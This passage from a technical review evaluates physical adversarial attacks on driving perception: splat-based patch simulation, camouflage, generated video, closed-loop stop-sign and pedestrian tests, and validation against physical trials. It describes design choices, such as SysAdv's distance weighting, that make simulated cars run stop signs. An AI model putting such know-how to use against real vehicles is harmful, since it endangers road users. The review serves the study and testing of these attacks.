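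The software then adjusts the blobs to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{keep}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{aux-rgb}}+\lambda_4\mathcal L_{\text{aux-alpha}}+\lambda_5\mathcal L_{\text{normal}} .$$

| Term | What it penalises | Fault it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Differences from the attacked picture, inside the patch area of the anchor view | A blurred or faded pattern |
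| Keep | Differences from the clean render, in the rest of the anchor view | Patch colours spilling onto the object or street |
| Aux-rgb | Differences from the clean render, outside the patch in other views | Damage to the scene that the anchor camera cannot see |
| Aux-alpha | Opacity outside the patch in other views | Haze or loose fragments in front of the scene |
| Normal | Movement of new blobs off the surface where they started | A pattern that floats in front of the object or sinks behind it |

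A hard limit on each new blob's movement backs up the last term.

Yuan and Zhang switched off one component at a time. The average error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333 when they didn't adjust the new blobs, and to 0.180 when they didn't adjust the old ones. The evidence for the other components is weak. Removing the terms for other views raised the depth error inside the patch only from 0.124 to 0.127, and removing the "keep" term reduced the error outside the patch from 0.028 to 0.001, although one would expect it to rise. The test measured pixels and depth, but not whether the attack still worked.

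The five terms keep the patch in place and leave the surrounding scene unchanged. None of them compares the pattern's appearance from the side with a picture of a real printed patch, because no such picture exists at that stage. Only a physical trial can show whether the victim model reacts to the simulated patch as it would to a printed one.

The output of AdvScene is an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which the fixed patch succeeds:

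$$\mathcal E=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}.$$

Each condition θ gives the camera's direction, its position relative to the object and its lens settings. S is 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 if it fails. If a patch works from two and three metres in front but fails from five metres, the envelope contains only the first two conditions. A single success rate would not show whether the attack fails at 50 metres or at five, a difference that matters a great deal to a driver.

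### Seven scenes and one classifier

For the physical check, Yuan and Zhang used three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit) and four indoor objects (a binder, an envelope, a book and a laptop). Each object had its own scene, with about 305 images on average. They printed a targeted patch for each object, attached it and photographed the object from many positions. They estimated the camera's position for every photograph and rendered the reconstruction from the same position. They attacked one image classifier, a Vision Transformer (ViT), which they had also used to compute the patches.

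They compared AdvScene with a simpler method that transforms the flat patch for each view and pastes it onto the clean render. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | 45° and over | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
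| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | 45° and over | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| 3 m and over | 0–15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
| 3 m and over | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

Yuan and Zhang summarise the last row as 99.30 per cent consistency for AdvScene and 93.54 per cent for pasting. They define consistency as

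$$1-\big|\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{rendered}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{physical}}\big| ,$$

so AdvScene's figure is 100 minus the 0.70 points between 45.96 and 45.26.

AdvScene's overall rate is almost right because errors in opposite directions cancel in this calculation. Its rate is too high in five of the eight groups and too low in the other three. The average absolute difference from the physical rate, with every group weighted equally, is 6.3 points.

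The pasted patch's overall rate benefits even more from errors that cancel out. The physical success rate in the close, oblique group was 0.19 per cent, which means at least one success in roughly 500 images, so that group must contain a quarter of the photographs or more. Pasting overestimated success there by almost 60 points, enough to raise its overall rate by about 14 points, but the overall rate is only 6.5 points too high because pasting underestimated success in six of the other seven groups. Its average error per group is 19.0 points, three times AdvScene's. The overall percentages therefore understate AdvScene's lead over pasting, even though they make AdvScene look more accurate than it is.

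The 99.30 per cent consistency compares overall success rates, so it also doesn't measure how often the printed and rendered patches gave the same outcome in a pair. If a printed patch succeeded from five camera positions and failed from five others, and the rendered one did the reverse, both would succeed half the time. Consistency would be 100 per cent, even though no pair agreed. With overall rates of 45.26 and 45.96 per cent, the share of agreeing pairs could be between 8.8 and 99.3 per cent. The true share is surely nearer the top, given how well most of the groups match. Yuan and Zhang had a render for every photograph, so they could have counted the pairs that agree, which would be a much better test of whether a reconstruction predicts individual failures.

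Some of the results are hard to interpret because the groups may contain different objects. At steep angles, the printed patch almost never worked from under a metre, but from one to three metres it succeeded 66.89 per cent of the time, its highest rate in the table. One or two objects with strong patches probably dominate the farther group, and objects with weaker patches the closer one, since stepping back a metre seems unlikely to reverse the effect of the angle. Results for each object would show whether this is the explanation.

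The pasted patch was also a weak baseline. Yuan and Zhang attribute its failure at close, oblique angles to the fact that such methods can keep a patch facing the camera when a real one would have turned away. But software given the four corners of a flat sign can slant the patch correctly without a reconstruction, as REAP does. The comparison therefore shows that careless pasting is misleading, but not how much a reconstruction adds to careful pasting.

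AdvScene's worst errors came at three metres and beyond, where it predicted 42.17 per cent for head-on views, against 24.70 per cent for the printed patch. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and in the camera's position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They therefore restrict their main conclusions to near and middle distances.

### Sweeps through 87 scenes

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from all sides, and 28 from Waymo's driving data. In each scene they changed nine settings one at a time: the camera's yaw, pitch and roll, its distance and two angles relative to the object, the zoom, and the object's horizontal and vertical position in the frame. Each setting took 91 values with three random variations, giving 2,457 views per scene. Because the other eight settings stayed at the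 anchor view, the sweeps don't test combinations of changes, such as a camera that is both further away and off to one side.

On CO3D, the targeted patches fooled the three classifiers mostly near the anchor view, and their success fell sharply as the camera moved away. Camera roll affected success least, because it leaves the patch the same size and shape. Attacks that only had to remove the correct label, or hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of viewpoints. For these attacks, Yuan and Zhang report the attack gain instead of the raw success rate.

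In the driving scenes, the attacks hid signs from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The gain fell faster than on CO3D and differed between the two sides of the anchor view. This asymmetry makes sense because the car already sees a roadside sign at a slant, so a step one way makes the view more frontal and a step the other way makes it steeper. The two detectors also failed under different conditions in the same scenes.

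Averaging over transformations (EOT) did the most to widen the range of views in which patches worked. Patches computed without it almost never succeeded away from the anchor view. Rotations of up to 5 degrees with small changes of scale helped slightly. Rotations of up to 20 degrees with scales from 0.7 to 1.25 helped a lot, but extending the rotations to 30 degrees brought no consistent further gain. The stronger settings also averaged over more views per step, from four to eight to sixteen, so part of the improvement may come from the larger sample. Geometric changes alone worked almost as well as the full set of transformations, while blur, noise and compression alone barely helped.

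The sweeps are less informative about a penalty on colours that a printer cannot produce, because the patches were rendered but not printed. A renderer can display those colours, so the sweeps could not show the penalty's main benefit. Changing the penalty's weight made little difference, and Yuan and Zhang conclude that the penalty neither widens nor much narrows the envelope.

Patches also failed to carry over between scenes. When Yuan and Zhang computed a patch for an object in one CO3D scene, such as a book, and put it on objects of the same kind in other scenes, it produced the attacker's label hardly more often than no patch did. They take this as evidence that patches depend strongly on the scene. Another reason may be that they made each patch from a single picture. Braunegg and colleagues optimised the APRICOT patches over many images, and those patches did make detectors report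 the attacker's chosen object in places the attackers had never seen, though not often.

The physical check supports only part of these results. It used a classifier and targeted patches, so it gives no direct evidence about the detectors or about attacks that hide objects. It included road signs but no driving scenes, and a car's camera is rarely within three metres of a sign. The sweeps measure distance as a multiple of the anchor distance, so a "near" view in a Waymo scene may well be further away than any view in the range where AdvScene proved accurate. The number of pixels the sign covers is probably what matters, and a physical check that grouped images by that number would transfer more easily to the driving scenes. The experiments also left out weather, changes in light, shadows and motion blur, which Yuan and Zhang list as limitations.

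### Blobs that change colour

A shiny car looks different from each side, so the standard method gives each blob a colour that varies with the viewing direction, using functions called spherical harmonics. An attacker who optimises these colours can end up with one pattern for the front view and another for the rear. No printer can produce both on the same surface, because ink on a matt sticker looks almost the same from every direction. Lou and colleagues found this fault in their own earlier method.

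In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025), researchers trained a splat scene on renders of a virtual car, with ordinary paint in 110 views and the texture of a road in 80 views from above. YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 ordinary views and missed it in 78 of the 80 altered ones. Some of this difference may come from the overhead angle, since the car never had its ordinary paint in those views. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) also uses appearance that changes with viewing angle, to hide attacks in publicly available splat scenes without knowledge of the victim model. Anyone who downloads a reconstructed street for testing should therefore check the objects in it from all sides first.

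Lou and colleagues' newer method, R-PGA, solved the problem by separating a surface's own colour from the light that falls on it. Each blob on the target has a base colour, a roughness, a metallic value and a surface direction. The renderer uses these to compute the blob's appearance under a chosen environment map, a panorama of the incoming light. The attacker may change only the base colour, which is the same from every side. The method also restores some control over lighting, at least on the target.

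R-PGA also addresses the weakness of averaging, which can leave a few views from which the pattern always fails. It keeps a running score of how badly the attack does under each combination of camera position and light, and samples the difficult combinations more often. Removing this step raised the average precision of six detectors on the camouflaged car from 0.068 to 0.097. Removing the separation of colour and light raised it to 0.126.

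These figures come from CARLA. To compare R-PGA fairly with simulator-based attacks, Lou and colleagues reconstructed the car from CARLA images instead of photographs, so the scores are not evidence that a real reconstruction is more faithful than a simulator. They also ran a physical trial, taking about 1,200 photographs per pattern of a 1:24 model Audi Q5 in strong, normal and low light. YOLOv3's average precision was 0.913 on the plain model and 0.284 with R-PGA's camouflage. Lou and colleagues name an extended version of RAUCA, at 0.345, as the best competitor, but ACTIVE did better in their own results, at 0.328, so R-PGA's lead is 4.4 points instead of 6.1.

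The trial also shows that a ranking from digital tests can reverse in physical ones. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, and in CARLA the GRAC attack scored 0.152 against YOLOv3, compared with 0.193 for ACTIVE. On the model car, GRAC scored 0.627 and ACTIVE 0.328. The two tests used different cars, distances and lighting, and no renders matched the camera positions of the photographs. The trial therefore confirms that R-PGA's camouflage works when printed, but doesn't test whether the reconstruction predicts when it will work.

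Other attacks change splats in ways that a sticker cannot reproduce. *3DGAA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimises the target's shape along with its colours, so carrying out the attack would require manufacturing an object. AdvScene excludes such attacks by design.

The reconstruction step can also be attacked. Some newer networks produce splats from a few photographs in a single pass, without fitting each scene separately. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied PGD to the two input photographs of one such network, and the scene it produced was badly damaged even though the changes to the photographs were too faint to see. These were digital changes aimed at the network, and a printed patch designed for a detector might not damage the reconstruction. AdvScene avoids this possible problem by reconstructing the clean scene first and adding the patch afterwards.

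### Scenes made by video generators

A generative video model produces frames from an input such as a text prompt, a first picture or a road layout. Some of these models are called world models because they predict how a scene will develop, often in response to an action. In principle, they can produce endless variety without any modelling or photography. According to NVIDIA's *World Simulation With Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, Cosmos Transfer 2.5 turns simulations and spatial inputs into photorealistic data. CARLA 0.9.16 can use a predecessor of this model.

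Such videos are already used to test driving software. *Challenger* (2025) describes a system that searches for dangerous but physically possible manoeuvres by other cars and then generates realistic video of them. The scenes considerably raised the collision rates of four driving models. This attack depends on the path of a car, so it still works when the picture contains small errors, but those errors may ruin an adversarial pattern.

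A generator produces plausible images. Its training data contains many ordinary billboards and few adversarial ones, so it may turn a strange pattern into something like an advertisement. Many generators also compress each frame before working on it, which can lose fine detail, and the pattern may change from one frame to the next. Yuan and Zhang rejected generative tools for editing their splat scenes because an edit can look right to a person while altering the small details that make the attack work.

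The pattern may also disturb the generator. *BadWorld* (2026) presents attacks that change the input image given to video world models. These models build each new stretch of video from earlier frames, so an error in one frame can spread to later ones. A patch computed against a detector might not have this effect, but if it did, the detector would fail because the generated street had become distorted.

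Good scores for image quality do not rule out errors in what a generated video shows. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked a generator of driving videos through the map and object boxes that control it. The attack succeeded in 55 per cent of targeted cases, while FID and FVD, standard measures of how far generated images and videos differ from real ones, worsened by only about 9 and 3.9 per cent.

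R-PGA uses a generator more cautiously. It renders the car from splats, has an image model repaint only the background to suit the new light, and puts the rendered car on top, so the camouflage stays as the attacker designed it. But the image model receives the rendered car as an input, so different camouflages could produce slightly different backgrounds, and the images would no longer be matched renders. Generating the background once, from the plain car, and reusing it for every pattern would prevent this. Lou and colleagues also trained the image model on CARLA scenes, so the relit streets may share some of the simulator's simplifications.

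Another option is to keep real video and add only the pattern. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) tracked flat surfaces through 933 clips of kitchen work and hand movements, recording where each surface lay in every frame and what covered it. They could then draw any texture at the recorded positions. They tested an adversarial texture on kitchen clips they had not used to compute it. Across three models that predict a person's next action, it turned an average of 41.1 per cent of correct predictions into wrong ones, compared with 5.4 per cent for a random texture.

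Xia and colleagues also collected 348 real clips for physical tests. For each sample, they filmed the surface clean, then with the printed texture, then with a plain white patch of the same size. The white patch is easy to track, so other researchers can draw new textures over it in footage with real camera motion. The formula that inserts these textures does not account for lighting, so they keep their original brightness. Attacks in REAP succeeded more often without relighting, so the 41.1 per cent figure may be too high for a printed texture in the same kitchens.

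## Testing the whole driving or robot system instead of single images

A camera in a moving car records the same stop sign dozens of times as the car approaches. An attack that hides the sign in half of those images may cause the car to drive through the junction, or may not change where it stops. Frame-level scores such as attack success rate (ASR) can be identical in both cases, so some researchers record what the vehicle does when the software drives it.

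### Open and closed loops

An open-loop test runs the software on stored images, and its outputs do not affect which image comes next. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer and brake a vehicle, and the next image shows the scene from the vehicle's new position. A closed-loop test of a robot arm with a camera on its wrist works the same way, so a bad movement changes the next image.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *AD²* that researchers can also test a complete driving system open loop, by comparing its planned path with an expert's recorded path. Using a simulator does not by itself make a test closed loop. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test that puts patches on trucks in CARLA and passes images from several viewpoints to a detector, but the detector's output does not control anything in the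 simulation. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which simulated pedestrians wear adversarial T-shirts, tests both whether the driving software detects pedestrians or a stop sign and whether the car comes to a complete stop.

Closed-loop tests can't keep renders matched between runs with and without a patch. Two runs can start from the same seed, but once the patch makes the car brake in one of them, the car's position differs between the runs and its camera records different images. Researchers therefore have to compare outcomes over many runs.

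### Where an error shrinks or grows

A conventional driving system passes information through four stages. The detector finds objects in each image, the tracker links them over time, the planner decides where to go and how fast, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

The tracker filters out many detection errors. It starts following an object after H consecutive detections, drops it after R consecutive misses, and fills shorter gaps by predicting the object's position. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, uses H = 4 and R = 6, so the tracker keeps a sign through five consecutive misses and drops it on the sixth. The detector must then find the sign in four consecutive frames before the tracker reports it to the planner again. Likewise, the tracker ignores three consecutive false detections, but a fourth creates an object that lasts until the detector has gone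 six frames without reporting it.

The planner can make a mistake irrelevant. If the detector misses a car in the next lane and the planner has no reason to change lanes, nothing happens. The controller sets a deadline, because a car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 35 miles per hour (15.6 m/s) needs 20 metres to stop if it brakes hard at 6 m/s², and 36 metres if it brakes more gently at 3.4 m/s². If the planner first receives the sign detection when the car is 25 metres away, only the hard-braking car stops in time.

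Steering errors can grow with each cycle of the control loop, because a car that drifts sideways gets an unusual view of the road, which may make its next steering command worse. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

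### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a tracker drops a sign after ten misses in a row, and an attack hides the sign in 60 per cent of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability that the detector misses ten given frames is

$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6 per cent. A five-second approach at 20 frames a second has 100 frames, so such a run has many chances to begin, and the probability of at least one is about 20 per cent.

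Real misses are not independent. At 30 miles per hour, a car moves only 67 centimetres between those frames, so the sign's size, angle and lighting hardly change. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, and misses cluster at particular distances and angles.

Where the misses cluster matters more than the average miss rate. Suppose two attacks each hide the sign in 60 of the 100 frames. The first works only in the first 60 frames, while the car is far away. The detector then finds the sign for the last two seconds, or 27 metres, which is enough to stop from 30 miles per hour with hard braking. The second attack works only in the last 60 frames. The misses begin about 40 metres from the sign, and the tracker drops the sign after ten misses, when the car is about 34 metres away. Unless another part of the system has stored the sign, the car may drive past it without stopping.

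### Stop signs and a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether published attacks on detectors make a car run a stop sign. They tested five pairings of attack and detector, using three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE). They printed full-sized signs, set them up beside a road and filmed them with a phone from 45 to 4 metres away. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured each detector's success in each range from at least 400 frames.

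They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in SVL, a driving simulator, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The simulator supplied the sign's true position, and the researchers randomly deleted detections at the rate they had measured outdoors for that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, and Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the car. The detector never processes a simulated image, so the results don't depend on how realistically the simulator draws a patch.

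None of the five pairings caused a violation in ten runs at each speed, although the best had hidden the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames. The detection rates for YOLOv5 show why. The last column is for SysAdv, a redesigned attack that Wang and colleagues developed in response.

| Distance to sign | Clean sign detected | With FTE | With FTE and SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |
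| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |

FTE works well beyond 30 metres, but the detector then finds the sign in time for the car to stop.

The 71.2 per cent figure also overstates the contrast. It comes from RP2 against YOLOv2, an old detector that never found even the clean sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the nine ranges, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign 66.4 per cent of the time, so the attack added only about five points, compared with 15 for FTE against YOLOv5.

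The result of zero violations also depends on the car's braking. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 35-mile-per-hour test of FTE with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of another driving system, Autoware. The car had to start braking 36 metres away, where FTE hides the sign almost completely. YOLOv5 detects even a clean sign poorly at that distance, and Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for a clean sign with this braking, so it is unclear how many of the failures the attack caused.

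Deleting detections at random also assumes, again, that misses within each range are independent. If an attack hides the sign in half the frames between 15 and 20 metres, independent draws rarely produce six misses in a row, but on a real road the misses might all be consecutive. Replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses would have preserved any clusters.

SysAdv changes how an attacker computes the pattern in two ways. First, it samples sign sizes in proportion to how often they appear as a car approaches, whereas earlier attackers optimised over all sizes equally. A sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed spends a number of frames near each size that is proportional to 1/s², with four times as many near 50 pixels as near 100. Second, SysAdv excludes distances at which the detector can't find a clean sign, and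 distances too short for the car to stop.

With both changes, the car ran the sign in 72 per cent of trials on average, compared with less than 30 per cent with either change alone. With both changes, the rate for YOLOv5 was 100 per cent at 35 miles per hour but only 10 per cent at 25, where the car can brake later and the attack has to work from closer. SysAdv requires full knowledge of the detector, and the patterns have not caused a real car to drive through a junction without stopping.

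A published attack did much better with pedestrians. Without SysAdv, an adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in an average of 47 per cent of runs across three detectors and three speeds. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions may be due to the detectors' weakness at a distance. Still, the finding that published attacks have no effect on the system applies to stop signs and does not necessarily extend to other objects.

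### Cars that remember signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against one commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and got much weaker results. They tried the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks, each computed against two public detectors because the cars' own software is secret. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

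Each car passed the printed signs three times at five miles per hour on the roof of an empty car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed every clean sign. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent. The average in the original papers' tests on other detectors was 51.6 per cent. In both successful combinations, the same car failed to display a stop sign.

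The researchers then placed a sign in view of each car for one or three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign stored until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary trackers drop an object within about three seconds.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. To hide a sign, the attack has to work throughout the approach, while a false sign needs to appear only once. Suppose the approach lasts long enough for m separate chances to memorise the sign, and the attack succeeds at chance j with probability f<sub>j</sub>. The researchers' scores are then, in simplified form,

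$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If an attack has a probability of 0.5 of working at each of five chances, a hiding attack, which must work every time, succeeds 3 per cent of the time, while an appearing attack, which needs to work only once, succeeds 97 per cent of the time. On real measurements of printed stop signs, the score fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent for RP2, from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent for FTE, and from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent for SIB.

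These products assume that the chances are independent, as the ten-miss example did. The low scores for RP2 and FTE depend little on this assumption, because each attack has a stretch of road where it hides the sign in at most 10 per cent of frames. However, RP2's weak stretch is between five and ten metres from the sign. At 25 miles per hour, even hard braking takes about ten metres, so detecting the sign there is too late to stop before it, yet the score still counts the attack as failed.

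Memory is also a doubtful explanation for the results on the four cars, and Wang and colleagues say only that it may be a major factor. The only car that an attack fooled has memory, and all six attacks on the only car without memory failed. The patterns may not have worked on the cars' detectors, which the researchers could not inspect.

The low speed probably helped the cars that store signs in memory. A 50-metre approach lasts 22 seconds at five miles per hour but less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. If the car needs one second to store a sign and the attack has a 0.9 probability of hiding the sign each second, the attack succeeds about 10 per cent of the time over 22 seconds and 66 per cent over four seconds.

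### A benchmark with retrained detectors

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, tested both detectors and driving agents in the CARLA simulator. Public versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 performed poorly on CARLA's images, so the researchers first retrained them on those images. The retrained models scored above 99 per cent average precision on cars without an attack. Versions trained on street photographs might react differently to attacks.

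One result suggests that the retraining left the detectors fragile. On one map, a random patch on the car lowered YOLOv5's average precision from 99.8 to 24.3 per cent, about nine tenths of the drop caused by an adversarial patch, which lowered it to 16.5. A random texture over the whole car had almost no effect, while two adversarial textures lowered average precision to 56.2 and 62.5 per cent. The detectors may only work well on cars that look like those in their CARLA training images, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

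Li and colleagues argue that errors in a detector need not harm the whole system, but they leave the patches out of their closed-loop tests. In those tests, a hostile car tries to cause a collision with either CARLA's rule-based Autopilot or an agent that learned to drive by trial and error. On one map, the hostile car raised the learned agent's collision rate from 11 per cent in normal traffic to 59 per cent, and Autopilot's from 0 to 21 per cent. These are useful tests of planning, but they don't show whether any of the patches would cause a crash.

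### Attacking an agent that learns to drive from its sensors

Some newer systems have no separate detector to attack. These end-to-end agents use one trained network to turn sensor data into a driving path or control commands. Sahu and colleagues tested two of them, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic in CARLA. Both combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses.

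The three attacks alter the camera images but not the lidar data. One imitates the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The third adds faint ghost objects, changing each pixel value by at most four or eight levels. All three are inserted digitally, although the first two imitate attacks on real hardware.

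CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. An agent that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian and two vehicles scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18. The table gives the results for blur.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser: score | Transfuser: route completed | Interfuser: score | Interfuser: route completed |
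|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% | 74.2 | 74.2% |
| Every 11th | 36 | 100% | 70 | 100% |
| Every 4th | 18 | 100% | 26.1 | 74.7% |
| All | 0.13 | 64.8% | 1.5 | 9.2% |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Blurring every eleventh frame, less than twice a second, still caused two collisions. A tracker that waits for six misses would ignore such isolated bad frames, so the agents seem to lack similar protection.

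The other attacks gave erratic results. Severe interference in every frame left Transfuser stuck after about three metres, while the same interference in every fourth frame did no harm. In three of Interfuser's nine interference tests, its score rose from 74.2 to 100, because without an attack it had driven so cautiously that it ran out of time. The offence counts are whole numbers, which suggests one run per setting. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation contains some randomness and that one changed action can alter everything after it. The collapse under continuous blur is probably too large to be chance, but confirming the smaller differences would take repeated runs on more routes.

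They also trained a detector to detect inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which came from the same three attacks it was trained on. It might miss a patch on a billboard, since a real object looks consistent across cameras and frames.

Wong, Li and Fung (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, combined the two parts that these studies keep separate. They streamed patches into the CARLA simulator as it ran, designed to make a car stop or steer, and tested them on three complete driving agents from CARLA's public leaderboard without changing the agents' code.

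### What the simulator allows and what it leaves out

A road test cannot safely repeat a collision with a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour. Even on the empty rooftop, driving past each of 14 signs three times took more than two hours per car. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 passes per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the sunlight would change completely. A simulator can repeat the approach in the same sunlight and change only the brakes or the tracker, which testers cannot adjust on a rented car.

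The stopping distances above assume a simplified vehicle whose brakes respond at once and grip evenly, so a car on a wet road would need to detect the sign earlier. The harm an attack causes also depends on traffic. An attack that makes a car brake for a false stop sign may look harmless on an empty simulated street but cause a crash when another car is following closely.

Leaving sensors out of a test can change the result in either direction. A printed T-shirt doesn't alter its wearer's shape, so lidar might detect a pedestrian whom the camera's detector misses, and radar might also help. The T-shirt tests used only a camera, so their collision rates may overstate the rate for a car that also has lidar and radar. Lidar can detect a stop sign's metal plate but is less help in reading what is printed on it.

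Transfuser and Interfuser crashed even with intact lidar data, so an extra sensor does not guarantee safety. Real lidar also has trouble with dark or shiny surfaces and bad weather, while radar gets strong reflections from metal and almost none from wood. A simulator that returns a clean distance for every surface makes these sensors look more dependable than they are. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. It connects CARLA to driving software alone, to the hardware that runs that software, or to a whole vehicle.

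## Checking simulated results against physical trials

Connecting a real car to CARLA, as MetAdv does, tests the car's hardware, but the images still come from a renderer. To learn whether a simulated attack would work on a street, researchers have to print the pattern, photograph it and compare the results with the simulated ones. The difference is called the sim-to-real gap.

### Finding the cause of a gap

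Suppose a patch hides a sign from a detector in 80 per cent of renders but 30 per cent of photographs. The printer, the camera or the simulated sunlight could have caused the 50-point gap, so each test below changes one possible cause and holds the others fixed.

| Possible cause | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Printing | Scan the printed pattern, use the scan as the texture in the simulator, and render the same views again |
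| Surface reflectance | Photograph a matt and a glossy print from the same position under the same lamp |
| Lighting | Keep the print and the camera still, move or dim one lamp, and make the same change in the simulator |
| Camera processing | Process one raw photograph with different settings for noise, sharpening and compression |
| Geometry | Put markers at known points and measure how far apart they appear in the render and the photograph |
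| Background clutter | Hang a plain sheet behind the object, then remove it, in both the real scene and the simulated one |
| Victim model | Run the model on renders and photographs of the same objects with no pattern on them |

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how accurately one printer reproduced colours. They wanted decals for vehicle roofs that would fool a vision model in images taken from a drone. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, on a scale where people can barely notice a difference of 1. The printed colours were also 46 per cent less vivid on average.

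They then computed two kinds of decal in simulation, keeping 17 other settings the same. One could use an even spread of digital colours, and the other only colours that the printer had produced. Averaged over three runs, the printable decal fooled DeepLabv3, a segmentation network, in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 65.5 per cent for the unrestricted one. Against CLIPSeg, which finds objects from a text description such as "a car", the printable decal did worse, at 43.4 per cent compared with 55.3. A limited palette therefore need not weaken an attack designed for it from the start. The patches that Biton and colleagues printed, which lost most of their effect, were not designed this way.

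Geometric errors can occur in the simulator as well as in the physical trial. Shrestha and colleagues placed nine large markers in their simulated city and checked where they appeared from 16 viewpoints. They found that the simulator measured object and camera positions from origins almost 40 metres apart. Correcting this brought the average error below one pixel.

In their physical trial, which used printed decals on die-cast model vehicles, somebody put the frame of printed markers together wrongly, and the team could no longer use it to work out the camera's position. They recovered the distance from the vehicle's known length instead:

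$$d=\frac{fL}{L_{\text{px}}}.$$

Here f is the focal length in pixels, L the vehicle's real length and L<sub>px</sub> its length in the photograph. If f is 3,000 and a 20-centimetre model spans 300 pixels, the camera is two metres away. A four-metre car would span as many pixels from 40 metres, so a scale model can replace a full-sized vehicle. The formula gives only the distance, and validation also requires the camera's direction.

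The victim model should be checked separately because it may behave differently on renders even without an attack. When Shrestha and colleagues gave CLIPSeg the description "a vehicle seen from above", it found no vehicle accurately enough for an attack to count, even without a decal. They report the attack success rate in that case as undefined because a rate of zero would have made CLIPSeg look perfectly robust.

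### A validation procedure

These tests fit into a single comparison between renders and photographs:

1. Run the victim model on renders and photographs of the same objects without a pattern, and record its accuracy on each.
2. Print the exact pattern tested in the simulator, along with a control pattern of the same size.
3. From each camera position, photograph the object clean, with the control and with the attack, keeping the light and exposure the same.
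4. Record the camera's position, direction and lens settings, and reproduce each view in the simulator.
5. Compare the results separately for each distance, angle and light level, and then for each matched pair of images.

The team should fix the number of trials in advance and publish all of them, including those in which the attack failed.

The control serves the same purpose as the random texture in the RAUCA tests. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated tests, RetinaNet failed on 5.3 per cent of vehicles with an adversarial decal and on 3.4 per cent with an ordinary design of the same size, so the adversarial pattern added less than two percentage points to the failure rate.

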